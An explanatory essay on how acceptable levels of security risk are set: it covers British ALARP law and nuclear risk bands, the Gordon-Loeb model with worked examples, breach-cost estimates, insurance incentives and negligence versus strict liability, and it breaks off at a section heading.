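# Acceptable security risk: who sets the level, and how liability, regulation and fines move it

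## What an acceptable level of risk is, and how a system is secured to it

An acceptable level of risk is the amount of risk above which a decision-maker must add protection or stop. People use the idea in computer security, payments, aviation, medicine and nuclear power because nobody in these fields can make a working system perfectly safe. Engineers cannot foresee every fault, protective equipment breaks down, staff make mistakes, and intruders look for openings that the designers missed. A system can come close to zero risk if nobody uses it, but then it has no benefit. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, from the radiation-protection specialists of the European ALARA Network, treats harm as an inescapable part of life, and safety as something that people balance against the benefits they would otherwise give up.

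A security budget therefore fixes a level of risk whether or not anyone writes the level down. Suppose a hospital runs software that sends drug doses to infusion pumps, and that with its present checks it can expect one fatal overdose in 100 years. For £90,000 a year it could add another check and bring this down to one in 1,000 years. The check would prevent 0.009 deaths a year on average, so each death prevented would cost £10 million. Managers who decline have decided that £10 million is too much, even if the minutes of their meeting record only that money was tight. (Economists place the ideal stopping point where the next pound of protection saves just a pound of expected loss.)

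Risk here means how likely a harm is combined with how bad it would be. A control is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as the dose check, encryption or a limit on who can log in. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. An organisation's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims, and a threshold translates that appetite into a specific limit for a particular system. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. The overdose involves a large externality because the hospital pays for the check, while the patient bears most of the harm if the check is missing.

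Standards bodies do not all define risk this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions. ISO 31000, the general risk standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can "treat" a risk by transferring it to someone else or by accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both options from their account of mitigation because neither reduces the harm. For example, insurance against overdose claims reduces a hospital's financial risk but does not make its patients less likely to die.

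### From an asset to a signature

Most risk standards share a core sequence. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and record-keeping running alongside. For the hospital, with the final acceptance spelled out, the work goes like this:

1. Name the asset and the harm. The asset is the set of dosing instructions, and the harm is a death from a wrong dose. Managers also have to decide where the system ends, for example whether the pump maker's remote-maintenance link belongs to it.
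2. Set the criterion, say one fatal overdose in 10,000 years. A criterion can also be a design rule, such as that no single failure may cause a death.
3. Estimate the risk without controls: how often dangerous orders arise, and how many of them would kill.
4. Add controls.
5. Estimate what remains and compare it with the criterion. If it is too high, go back to step 4 or switch the system off.
6. Have an accountable person accept the residual risk.
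7. Monitor the system, and repeat the exercise when the equipment, the staff or the threats change.

The criterion for acceptable risk comes before the estimate of the system's risk, because managers who decide what is acceptable after seeing the estimate will be tempted to accept whatever risk they already have.

Step 6 makes a named person responsible for the decision. In US federal agencies, that person is the "authorizing official" in the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This senior official reads the assessment of the system's controls and the plan for fixing its known weaknesses, decides whether the system may operate, and answers for the outcome. Only government personnel can hold the role, so an agency cannot pass it to a contractor. The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) from Britain's Office for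 Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly gives prime responsibility for safety to the company that holds the site licence, which cannot delegate it. The company must also produce a "safety case" that its directors and senior managers can rely on. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the company's controls are adequate.

Organisations often keep accepting a risk after the reason for accepting it has gone. ONR allows periods of heightened risk, for instance while engineers repair an ageing plant, but an operator cannot justify such a period solely by its short duration. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who repeatedly extend the period because the work is unfinished. The same problem arises in a computer system when a server has a known flaw and managers renew its 90-day exemption every quarter.

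### "Reasonably practicable"

None of these steps determines what the criterion should be. British safety law has long defined one in two parts, a balancing test and a set of numerical bands, which people often confuse with each other.

The balancing test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner when part of an underground roadway gave way. Timber already supported about half of that section, and securing the rest would have cost little compared with the danger. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable", as CASCAIDr's note on the case (2017) explains. The court held that this phrase is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice,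 "whether in money, time or trouble", according to the passage quoted in *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The owner is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

Parliament used the same idea in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, under which employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call the result ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for its inspectors, ONR reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why should the operator not do it? For familiar hazards, established good practice usually provides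 the answer without a calculation. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant, so a struggling company must meet the same standard as a rich one. HSE also counts avoided evacuations, food bans and land-use restrictions among a measure's benefits, so the decision includes some losses that the company's own accounts would leave out.

The courts have never said how much disproportion is "gross". ONR cites factors that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor: up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. The choice of factor can decide whether a safety measure is required. Suppose the hospital values a prevented death at £4 million. Its extra check then yields £36,000 of expected benefit a year and costs £90,000, or two and a half times as much. The hospital could reject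 the check under ordinary cost-benefit analysis or a factor of two, but would have to buy it under a factor of ten.

This tilt towards safety has critics. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, recalls that a Supreme Court judge in 2011 called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government set up to speed up reactor building, recommended in November 2025 that the law require only proportionate measures. The government instead promised in its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and hoped to finish by the end of the year. There is a reasonable case for keeping some tilt, because the company that weighs a safety measure also pays for it, and its estimate of a rare accident could easily be wrong by more than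 a factor of two.

### Three bands of risk

HSE published the numerical bands for nuclear power in 1988 and revised them in 1992. The bands classify risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. A "tolerable" risk here is one that society is willing to live with to secure some benefit. The figures below are yearly risks of death for one person, as ONR restates them in its 2026 draft.

| Band | Worker | Member of the public | Regulator's response |
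|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Demands urgent reduction and considers closure |
| Tolerable, if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Looks harder as the risk rises |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not normally press for more |

The boundaries come from comparison with risks that people already run. According to ONR, a risk is unacceptable if it would be too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing and mining, and broadly acceptable if it resembles the risk of crossing a road. HSE never meant the nuclear limits to apply unchanged everywhere. It noted in its 1992 report that some hazards are more readily acceptable than others, but that there is always a need to be clear about the risks and the limits.

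A figure for the risk to one person can also obscure the risk of a catastrophe, because a small risk to each of a million people may come from a single possible accident that would kill thousands. ONR therefore has a separate measure for accidents that would kill 100 people or more. It treats a total frequency above 1 in 100,000 a year as unacceptable, and in the draft it pays less attention to frequencies below 1 in 10 million a year.

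The ALARP duty applies in all three bands, although diagrams often put the label only in the middle one, which suggests otherwise. The operator of a plant in the lowest band still breaks the law by ignoring a cheap and obvious improvement, though an inspector is unlikely to look for it. An old plant can still be in the top band after its operator has done everything reasonably practicable. ONR would let such a plant keep running only if no reasonably practicable option could reduce the risk further in the short term, and would want a clear plan to reduce it as soon as possible.

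### Why attacks break the arithmetic

Once a criterion is set, engineers can use it to work out how much protection to build. Suppose the hospital's software would cause a fatal overdose once every 10 years without controls, and the hospital will tolerate one every 10,000 years, counted across all its patients. The controls must then cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 a year, a 1,000-fold reduction.

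One way to meet the criterion is to use three checks that each miss one dangerous order in ten: a limit in the ordering software, a pharmacist's review, and a limit in the pump. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the same dangerous order with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which meets the criterion exactly. Safety engineers build nuclear plants on the same principle, which they call defence in depth. ONR describes five levels, from conservative design to emergency response, and wants them to be independent where possible. Aviation regulators also use numerical targets for failures.

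The chance that all three checks fail is 0.001 only if they fail independently. Suppose they all rely on one table of safe doses, and the table is wrong for one dangerous order in 100. Then the chance that all three fail is about 0.011, and the hospital should expect a death about once in 900 years, eleven times the rate it meant to allow. Engineers can find and remove shared causes like this, perhaps by giving the pump its own table. They can use physics and past failures as guides, and the faults do not adapt to the repairs.

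An attacker who steals an administrator's password can edit the shared table on purpose, so a weakness that mattered for one order in 100 now matters every time. Multiplying the three figures is valid only if the first check's failure doesn't make the second more likely to fail, and attackers look for a route where it does.

Attackers also choose where to enter. Suppose 99 of every 100 accidental bad orders come through the ordering screen, which has all three checks behind it, and the other comes through the maintenance link, which has only one. About two accidental bad orders in 1,000 then get through, which means one death in roughly 5,000 years. An attacker will use the link every time. If an attacker tries in one year out of ten, the expected interval between deaths drops to 100 years with the same controls in place. This assumes that each attacker tries only once. An attacker who can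 retry a defence that fails one time in ten has an 88% chance of getting through within 20 attempts, if each attempt is independent.

The starting figure is also unreliable. "Once in 10 years" may fairly describe typing errors in a hospital whose staff and software change slowly. But the number of attacks depends on what the target is worth, what the tools cost and who wants to attack it, all of which can change within weeks. A decade with few incidents is therefore much weaker evidence about future attacks than about future accidents.

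Layers are still worth having against an attacker. They take time to defeat, they give defenders more chances to notice, and someone with only a password cannot reach a mechanical limit inside the pump. But multiplying the layers' failure probabilities does not carry over from safety to security. A security team learns more by asking what an attacker would need for the easiest complete route to the harm, and which single theft or bribe would open several layers at once. RAND, a US research organisation, grades its security levels for AI developers by the strongest attacker each should stop. ONR has separate principles for safety and security. Even for safety, it lets inspectors concentrate on the size of the hazard when they know too little about the likelihood.

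### Who can move the level

The hospital's managers sign off on the residual risk, but others influence how much risk they accept. Customers can switch providers or write security terms into a contract, though a patient arriving by ambulance can do neither. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover until the client adds a control. Courts can award damages after the event, and a ruling such as *Edwards* changes what every other owner must do. Regulators can set limits, inspect and fine. The people exposed to the risk can vote, protest and respond to consultations if they know the risk exists.

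Several of these groups have been trying to change Britain's nuclear limits at the same time. The 2025 taskforce concluded that the government, not individual regulators, must define what risk is tolerable, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Ministers largely agreed. In their March 2026 response, they argued that the nuclear sector had become too cautious, and compared ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year for people living near a site with the 2.6 that the average person in Britain receives from all sources. They promised an expert panel to define the bands for nuclear use by June. The Chancellor of the Exchequer also wrote to the industry and its regulators to ask how they intended to increase their risk appetite within the law, according to evidence given to the UK Parliament. World Nuclear News reports in *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement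 reforms* (2026) that the Chancellor also asked whether the people who manage risk had the power to make proportionate judgements about what is acceptable.

In a July 2026 consultation document, published before the panel reported, ONR proposed raising the 0.02 figure to 0.1. It also proposed renaming its "basic safety objectives" as "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that they show inspectors where to stop pressing operators and are not targets for operators. Members of the public, whose exposure the figure describes, had eight weeks to comment, until 18 September. ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026 and to adjust the framework again after the panel reported. At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the government's clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late.

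## The case for letting the organisation choose

Most companies that run computers have no equivalent of the nuclear bands. Their managers set the security budget alongside those for salaries, stock and advertising, and there is a serious argument that they should.

The managers of an online shop know things an outsider would have to ask them, such as which databases would do damage if they leaked, how long the site can be down before customers go elsewhere, and which safeguards the staff would find a way around. They also know what else the security budget could be spent on, such as fire exits or fixing a faulty product. Sasha Romanosky of RAND, in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?* (2019), points out that anyone who wants firms to treat security as one business risk among many must accept that a careful assessment will sometimes rank other risks above it. The firm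 also has a reason to choose well, because after a breach it pays the investigators, loses sales and settles the lawsuits.

The Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, goes furthest in arguing that organisations should choose their own level of security risk. It compares the choice to guarding a warehouse, where a company that loses 5% of its stock to theft will not hire more guards if they would cost 6%. In its view, a company's business plan determines what level of security is responsible for that company. It argues that if the government wants more protection, for instance because an attack on a power company is also an attack on the country, the government should pay for the difference.

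### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland's business school, gave this view its standard mathematical form. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, imagine a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list, and one decision to make about how much more to spend on protecting it. The model has four quantities:

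- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds nothing to its present security.
- L, the potential loss, is what a breach would cost the firm, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks.
- z is the extra spending.
- S(z, v), the breach probability function, is the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z.

Without extra spending, the firm's expected loss is vL. Spending z reduces that loss to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is (v − S(z, v))L − z.

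Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S. First, information that nobody could breach stays safe at any level of spending. Second, if the firm spends nothing, the breach probability stays at v. Third, every extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before, and the firm can get as close to zero as it likes without ever reaching it. They also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, so it regards a 10% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000.

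Under the economists' stopping rule, a firm should spend until the last dollar reduces expected loss by just one dollar. The rule then becomes −S′(z, v) × L = 1, where S′ is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises. If even the first dollar reduces expected loss by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

### One firm, worked through

Suppose an online shop is certain to face one attack this year. The attack has a 50% chance of success (v = 0.5) and a breach would cost $2 million (L), so the shop's expected loss is $1 million. Suppose also that S = v/(az + 1), the simplest function in one of the two families Gordon and Loeb studied. The constant a measures how much protection a dollar buys. Here it is 0.00001 per dollar, so the first $100,000 spent halves the chance of a breach.

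| Extra spending | Breach probability | Expected loss | Saved by the latest $100,000 | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $1,000,000 | | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $200,000 | 16.7% | $333,000 | $167,000 | $533,000 |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | $250,000 | $83,000 | $550,000 |
| $900,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 |

Only the first two $100,000 increments are worth spending in full, so the best amount to spend lies between $200,000 and $300,000. For this function, the condition is avL/(az + 1)² = 1. Since avL is 10, az + 1 is the square root of 10, about 3.162, which makes z about $216,000. The breach probability is then 0.5/3.162, or 15.8%. The shop still expects to lose $316,000 to breaches, and adding the security spending brings its total cost to about $532,000.

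The shop therefore rationally accepts a 15.8% chance of a breach. Reducing the chance to 5% would cost $900,000 and still leave $100,000 of expected loss, so the shop would be no better off than if it had done nothing.

If 1,000 identical shops followed the formula, attackers would breach about 158 of them, and each breach would look like negligence to an outsider. Romanosky argues that a breach does not prove that a firm spent too little, and that an end to all breaches would suggest that firms were spending too much. He adds that researchers have made little effort to test whether firms already spend the right amount, and so have little basis for rejecting the idea. By the same reasoning, a firm should not offer a clean record as proof of good security, since half of the shops that spend nothing in this example also avoid a breach.

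### Where the 37% comes from

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss for either of their families of functions. The shop's ceiling would be $368,000, and it spends 21.6% of its expected loss.

The 37% figure is easiest to derive from the second family, S = v^(az + 1), in which every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining breach probability. If the first dollar saves x dollars, optimal spending as a share of expected loss is ln(x)/x. When x is 1 or less, security is too expensive to be worth buying. When x is very large, security is so effective that a small budget removes nearly all the risk. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x = e (about 2.72). A firm reaches this ceiling only when security is moderately good value, so a manager who uses 37% as a rule of thumb for the budget will usually spend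 more than the model's optimum.

The model also implies that a firm should not always spend most on its weakest system. With the second function and the same values of a and L, the shop should spend about $279,000 if its vulnerability is 50%, about $607,000 at 90%, and nothing at 95%. At 95%, the first $100,000 would lower the breach probability only to 90.25%, which reduces the expected loss by $95,000. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information.

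That advice depends on the shape of the function. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, uses an invented appliance manufacturer as an example and assumes that the weakest systems are generally the easiest to improve. The manufacturer spends $3 million protecting a $100 million database, which cuts the chance of a breach from 80% to 1.25%. It spends $4 million on another database of the same value, which cuts the chance from 20% to 4%. The model doesn't determine which assumption a particular company should make.

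The 37% ceiling does not apply to every function that fits Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that satisfy all the assumptions but have optimal spending close to 50% of expected loss. When he relaxed one smoothness condition, it came close to 100%. Lelarge and Baryshnikov later proved that the ceiling holds for a wide class of functions, those in which each dollar removes the same share of the remaining breach probability as the dollar before, or a smaller one.

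Real security work can easily fall outside that class. Suppose a company is replacing passwords with physical keys, one account at a time. It gains little while some accounts still accept a password, because attackers will look for those accounts. Converting the last ten may do more good than converting the first ninety. For a project like that, it can make sense to spend nearly as much as the expected loss, or not to start at all.

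### What a breach costs the firm

A firm needs a value for L to use the formula. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarises Romanosky's estimate from a commercial dataset of 12,000 incidents. A typical incident cost a US company about $200,000, roughly what such a company spent on information security in a year, and most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. Romanosky compared this with an estimate that businesses lose 5% of revenue to fraud, and suggested that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". The security technologist Bruce Schneier was blunter in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016), writing that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

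The figures have risen since. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a later and larger version of the same commercial data. In 2024 prices, the median incident between 2015 and 2024 cost $603,000, and the trend in the median rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. The median loss rose from 0.08% to 0.65% of the victim's annual revenue, and a typical firm's chance of having at least one incident in a year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. Romanosky's dollar figure is therefore out of date, but his comparison largely holds, since a typical incident still costs less than 1% of revenue.

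A more serious problem is that the formula needs the average loss, and the typical loss is a poor guide to it. The average incident in the Cyentia Institute data cost $14 million, 23 times the median, because a few incidents were enormous. One in twenty cost more than $32 million, and the same share cost more than the victim's annual revenue. The next table shows what the online shop would do with the same function and each of these published figures as L.

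| Figure used for L | Optimal spending | Breach probability accepted |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (typical incident, RAND) | $0 | 50% |
| $603,000 (median 2015–2024, Cyentia Institute) | $74,000 | 28.8% |
| $2.9 million (median in 2024, Cyentia Institute) | $281,000 | 13.1% |
| $14 million (average 2015–2024, Cyentia Institute) | $737,000 | 6.0% |

The last row needs adjusting for a small shop, because losses at giant companies push up the average. For firms with revenue under $100 million, the median loss was $357,000, and one incident in twenty cost more than $9.1 million. Insurance claims also differ by company size. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion came to $5 million or more, compared with 24% from larger companies.

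Other published figures differ even more. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations* compares an insurer's survey with IBM's figures. Organisations with more than 1,000 employees reported median costs of $24,000 over 12 months in the survey, while IBM's average was $3.86 million per breach. The paper warns that such estimates cover different populations and count different things. Baker Donelson's *Ten Key Insights from IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives IBM's 2025 averages as $4.44 million worldwide and $10.22 million in the United States. A manager can find a source to support either a large or a small security budget.

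All these totals may also miss much of what firms pay. The Cyentia Institute counts mainly direct costs that appear in public records. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) uses the quarterly accounts of US listed companies to compare those affected by 338 incidents with similar companies in the same industries that had none. Two quarters after an incident, the affected companies' overheads were about 7% higher relative to the comparison group, or about $35 million for a company with quarterly overheads of $500 million. Their liabilities were also about 7% higher. Ransomware, which locks a company out of its own systems until it pays, cut earnings for several quarters, whereas data breaches mostly led companies to borrow and invest without a lasting fall in operating income. Some of the extra money bought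 better systems, so not all of it is loss, but $35 million in one quarter is still far more than $200,000.

### An attacker who responds

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm's spending does not affect how often anyone attacks it. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs. The firm chooses its security first, and the attacker then makes as many attempts as are profitable, given the cost of an attempt (c), the value of a success (G) and the chance that each attempt works (s).

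As security improves from a low level, the attacker at first makes more attempts, because more are needed to get in. Beyond a certain point the attacker makes fewer, and stops completely once s drops below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is roughly the cost of one attempt divided by the prize. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to stop the attempts the "price of deterrence".

Suppose the online shop faces an attacker of this kind, for whom each attempt costs $10,000 and a break-in is worth $200,000. If the shop has spent its $216,000, each attempt has a 15.8% chance of success. The attacker will find about seven attempts worthwhile, and there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. The shop's expected loss is then about $1.4 million, compared with $316,000 in the simpler model. This attacker gives up only when the chance per attempt falls to 4.9%, which costs the shop $925,000 to achieve.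 Spending that much is the shop's cheapest option, even though it is more than four times the original budget.

Ebel and Mitra find that a rational firm may spend up to the whole potential loss, and that the best policy can change abruptly. In one of their examples, a breach costs the firm $100,000 and gains the attacker the same amount, while each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. If the initial vulnerability is 79%, the firm should spend about $90,000 to deter the attacker completely. At 81% it should spend nothing, because deterrence has become too expensive and partial protection would mostly lead to more attempts. Under the one-sided formula, the firm would spend about $26,000 at 79%.

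None of this shows that somebody else should choose. A firm can account for attackers' behaviour in its calculation, and it may know better than a regulator which attackers want its data. It also sees attacks on its own systems first, so it is well placed to respond quickly, provided that somebody there is watching and has the authority to spend. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, start from evidence that attacks come in bursts, for example after someone publishes a new software flaw. In their model, each attack makes another more likely for a while, and security decays as technology ages. A firm that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one with a fixed plan.

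### Poor estimates and other people's losses

A firm has to estimate v and the shape of S as well as L, and even writers who favour letting firms choose admit to large gaps in knowledge here. Romanosky says that the security field has failed to identify which controls work best. *Investing in Cybersecurity* says that there is no absolute procedure for finding out how much protection another million dollars would buy. A firm cannot simply read the answer from past data. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, explains that companies often buy security after a breach, so higher spending tends to go with more attacks in the raw figures.

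The lack of good estimates is a problem for the Internet Security Alliance's proposal that regulators replace their checklists with each company's own risk assessment, produced with commercial methods such as FAIR. Romanosky says companies cannot use FAIR and some other frameworks to tell whether they are safer than last year, because these frameworks rely on subjective judgements and limited data.

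The best reply is that a firm does not need precise figures. Suppose the online shop's true potential loss is $2 million but its managers believe it is $1 million. They spend $124,000, and the shop's total expected cost is about $571,000, only 7% above the minimum. If they believe the potential loss is $4 million, they spend $347,000 and the total is the same. Near the best level of spending, the savings from a smaller budget almost cancel the extra losses, so an error by a factor of two in either direction adds little to the owners' costs.

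It matters much more to anyone else who would suffer from a breach. The shop accepts a 22% chance of a breach in the first case and an 11% chance in the second. The owners have little reason to care which they end up with, but the shop's customers are twice as likely to have their data stolen in the first case. I don't expect better estimates to remove this difference between the owners' and customers' stakes, because it comes from the shape of the cost curve.

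Managers may also weigh the loss differently from owners. A security chief whose department pays for every control, but who expects to change jobs before a breach comes to light, has a reason to spend less than the owners want. If the chief counts the full cost of controls but only half the cost of a breach, the result is the same as halving L, with $124,000 of spending and a 22% chance of a breach. A board can correct for this through pay and supervision, but it needs to see what breaches cost. Shareholders have a harder time seeing this, since Mutallimov and colleagues found that companies' public disclosures only partly reflect the costs in their accounts.

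Gordon and Loeb themselves exclude catastrophes and the protection of national assets, because nobody is risk-neutral about a loss large enough to ruin them. The exclusion also covers breaches that would cost several times a company's assets. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so its owners have no financial reason to consider the excess.

L also leaves out the losses a breach causes customers and other outsiders. Gordon, Loeb and their co-authors later added those losses to the formula, but a firm has no financial reason to use the larger figure unless somebody makes it pay. Romanosky answers that most people whose data leaks suffer no identifiable harm, and that lawmakers should establish whether an externality exists before trying to correct it.

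### What insurers add

An insurer sees the losses of many firms and pays for them, so it could in principle supply both the missing data and the missing incentive. But insurance could also weaken the firm's existing incentive. Suppose the online shop insures its $2 million loss with a deductible of $200,000, the part it must pay itself, and the premium does not depend on its security. A breach would then cost the shop only $200,000. The first dollar it spends on extra security would reduce its expected loss by just one dollar, and each later dollar would reduce it by less, so the shop spends nothing and the breach probability stays at 50%.

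If the premium instead falls in step with the expected claim, the shop gains from every reduction in risk through both the deductible and the premium, so it goes back to spending $216,000. An insurer that cannot calculate such a premium can still require particular controls as a condition of cover.

Romanosky's research on insurance policies suggests that insurers were far from pricing them well. Some sent applicants a questionnaire about their security but did not always use the answers to calculate the premium. Many of the factors they did use, such as the company's size, its industry and the amount of cover, had nothing to do with its precautions. In 2016 he had proposed lower premiums for firms that take specified steps. In a passage from that year that OODA Loop quotes, he noted that more than 70 insurers offered cyber policies, but there was as yet no evidence that firms were improving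 their security in response.

These observations are old, and ransomware has since changed what insurers pay for, so they are weak evidence about the market today. Romanosky expected insurers to improve as they compared the precautions of clients who had suffered losses with those of clients who had not. Large losses at small firms are rare, which slows this learning. Only 66 of the 8,936 claims from smaller companies that NetDiligence analysed reached $5 million. Even an insurer that learned which controls work would ask only for those that reduce its own claims. If the policy does not cover a harm to the shop's customers, neither the shop nor its insurer has a financial reason to prevent it.

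## The case for making the party that could prevent the harm pay for it

A court can supply that reason by ordering the shop to compensate its customers. Liability is a legal duty to bear or compensate a loss. People who favour it as a way to control risk want each loss to fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party will then weigh the cost of protection against all of the harm. They do not want judges to set every company's security budget.

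Suppose a breach costs the online shop $2 million, as before, and also costs its customers $3 million in fraud and wasted time. A shop that ignores its customers' losses spends about $216,000 and accepts a 15.8% chance of a breach. If it had to count the full $5 million, its best budget would be $400,000, which would cut the chance of a breach to 10%. The extra $184,000 would prevent about $291,000 of expected loss, most of it to customers.

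Economists call the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider". Moore (2024) points out in *Security Economics* that this may not be the party at fault. If a thief steals a shop's customer list, the thief is to blame, but a court in another country may never find the thief, and the shop could have locked the database.

### The Hand test

The best-known legal formula for how much care is enough comes from a court case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the ropes on a row of moored barges, which soon broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker's propeller, which tore a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the attendant who should have been aboard had left the evening before. The court had to decide whether the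 barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B < PL. Hand put no figures into the formula. He cited the crowded harbour, the short January days and the wartime traffic, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and the two companies involved in moving the barges bore a third each.

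Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent. Suppose the online shop already spends $216,000 and could give physical login keys to everyone who can open customer records. The keys would cost $84,000 a year and cut the chance of a breach from 15.8% to 12.5%. That would save the shop about $66,000 a year in expected losses, so it has no commercial reason to buy them. But the keys would also save its customers about $99,000, bringing the total benefit to roughly twice the cost. A court applying the Hand test would therefore find the shop negligent for not buying them.

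The same test also sets the point at which the shop may stop spending. Once it spends $400,000, another $100,000 for overnight monitoring would prevent only $83,000 of loss, so it could decline the monitoring and owe its customers nothing. Unlike *Edwards*, the test gives no extra weight to safety. A British regulator using a disproportion factor of two would expect the shop to buy the monitoring.

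### Who chooses the level of care

The Hand test is part of negligence law, under which a firm pays for harm only if its care fell below a standard the court sets. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the standard result that both rules lead to the same level of care, provided courts choose the right standard, every victim recovers in full and the firm can pay. The table applies this to the online shop.

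| Rule | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Shop's expected total cost | Customers' expected uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $216,000 | 15.8% | $532,000 | $474,000 |
| Negligence, with the standard at $400,000 | $400,000 | 10% | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Strict liability | $400,000 | 10% | $900,000 | $0 |

Under negligence, the shop meets the standard because falling short would leave it bearing its customers' losses as well as its own, at a total cost of more than $900,000. Under strict liability, it spends $400,000 because that gives the lowest total cost. A court applying negligence must work out the best level of care and then establish what the firm did. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm, and the firm, which knows its own systems, works out how to reduce it.

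Strict liability also affects whether a firm does something risky at all. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses driving as an example. Under negligence, a careful driver isn't liable for accidents, and so has no reason to consider the remaining danger to other people when deciding how much to drive. The shop makes a similar decision about how much data to keep. Suppose the customers' $3 million loss would come entirely from stored card details, which bring in an extra $150,000 a year by making repeat purchases easier. Under negligence, keeping the details raises the shop's costs by only $68,000, so it keeps them. Under strict liability, keeping them costs $368,000, so it deletes them. Deletion is better overall because the details cost the shop and its customers together far more than they earn. A court could in principle find that storing the data was negligent, but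 courts mostly judge how carefully a firm does something, and seldom how much of it the firm does.

Despite these advantages, courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and generally require the activity to be uncommon too. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell accepts the first requirement but rejects the second, because it exempts every common activity, however dangerous. Almost every company keeps a customer database, so under the courts' approach the practice would not be eligible for strict liability, however damaging a leak was.

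### When the people guarding a system do not bear the loss

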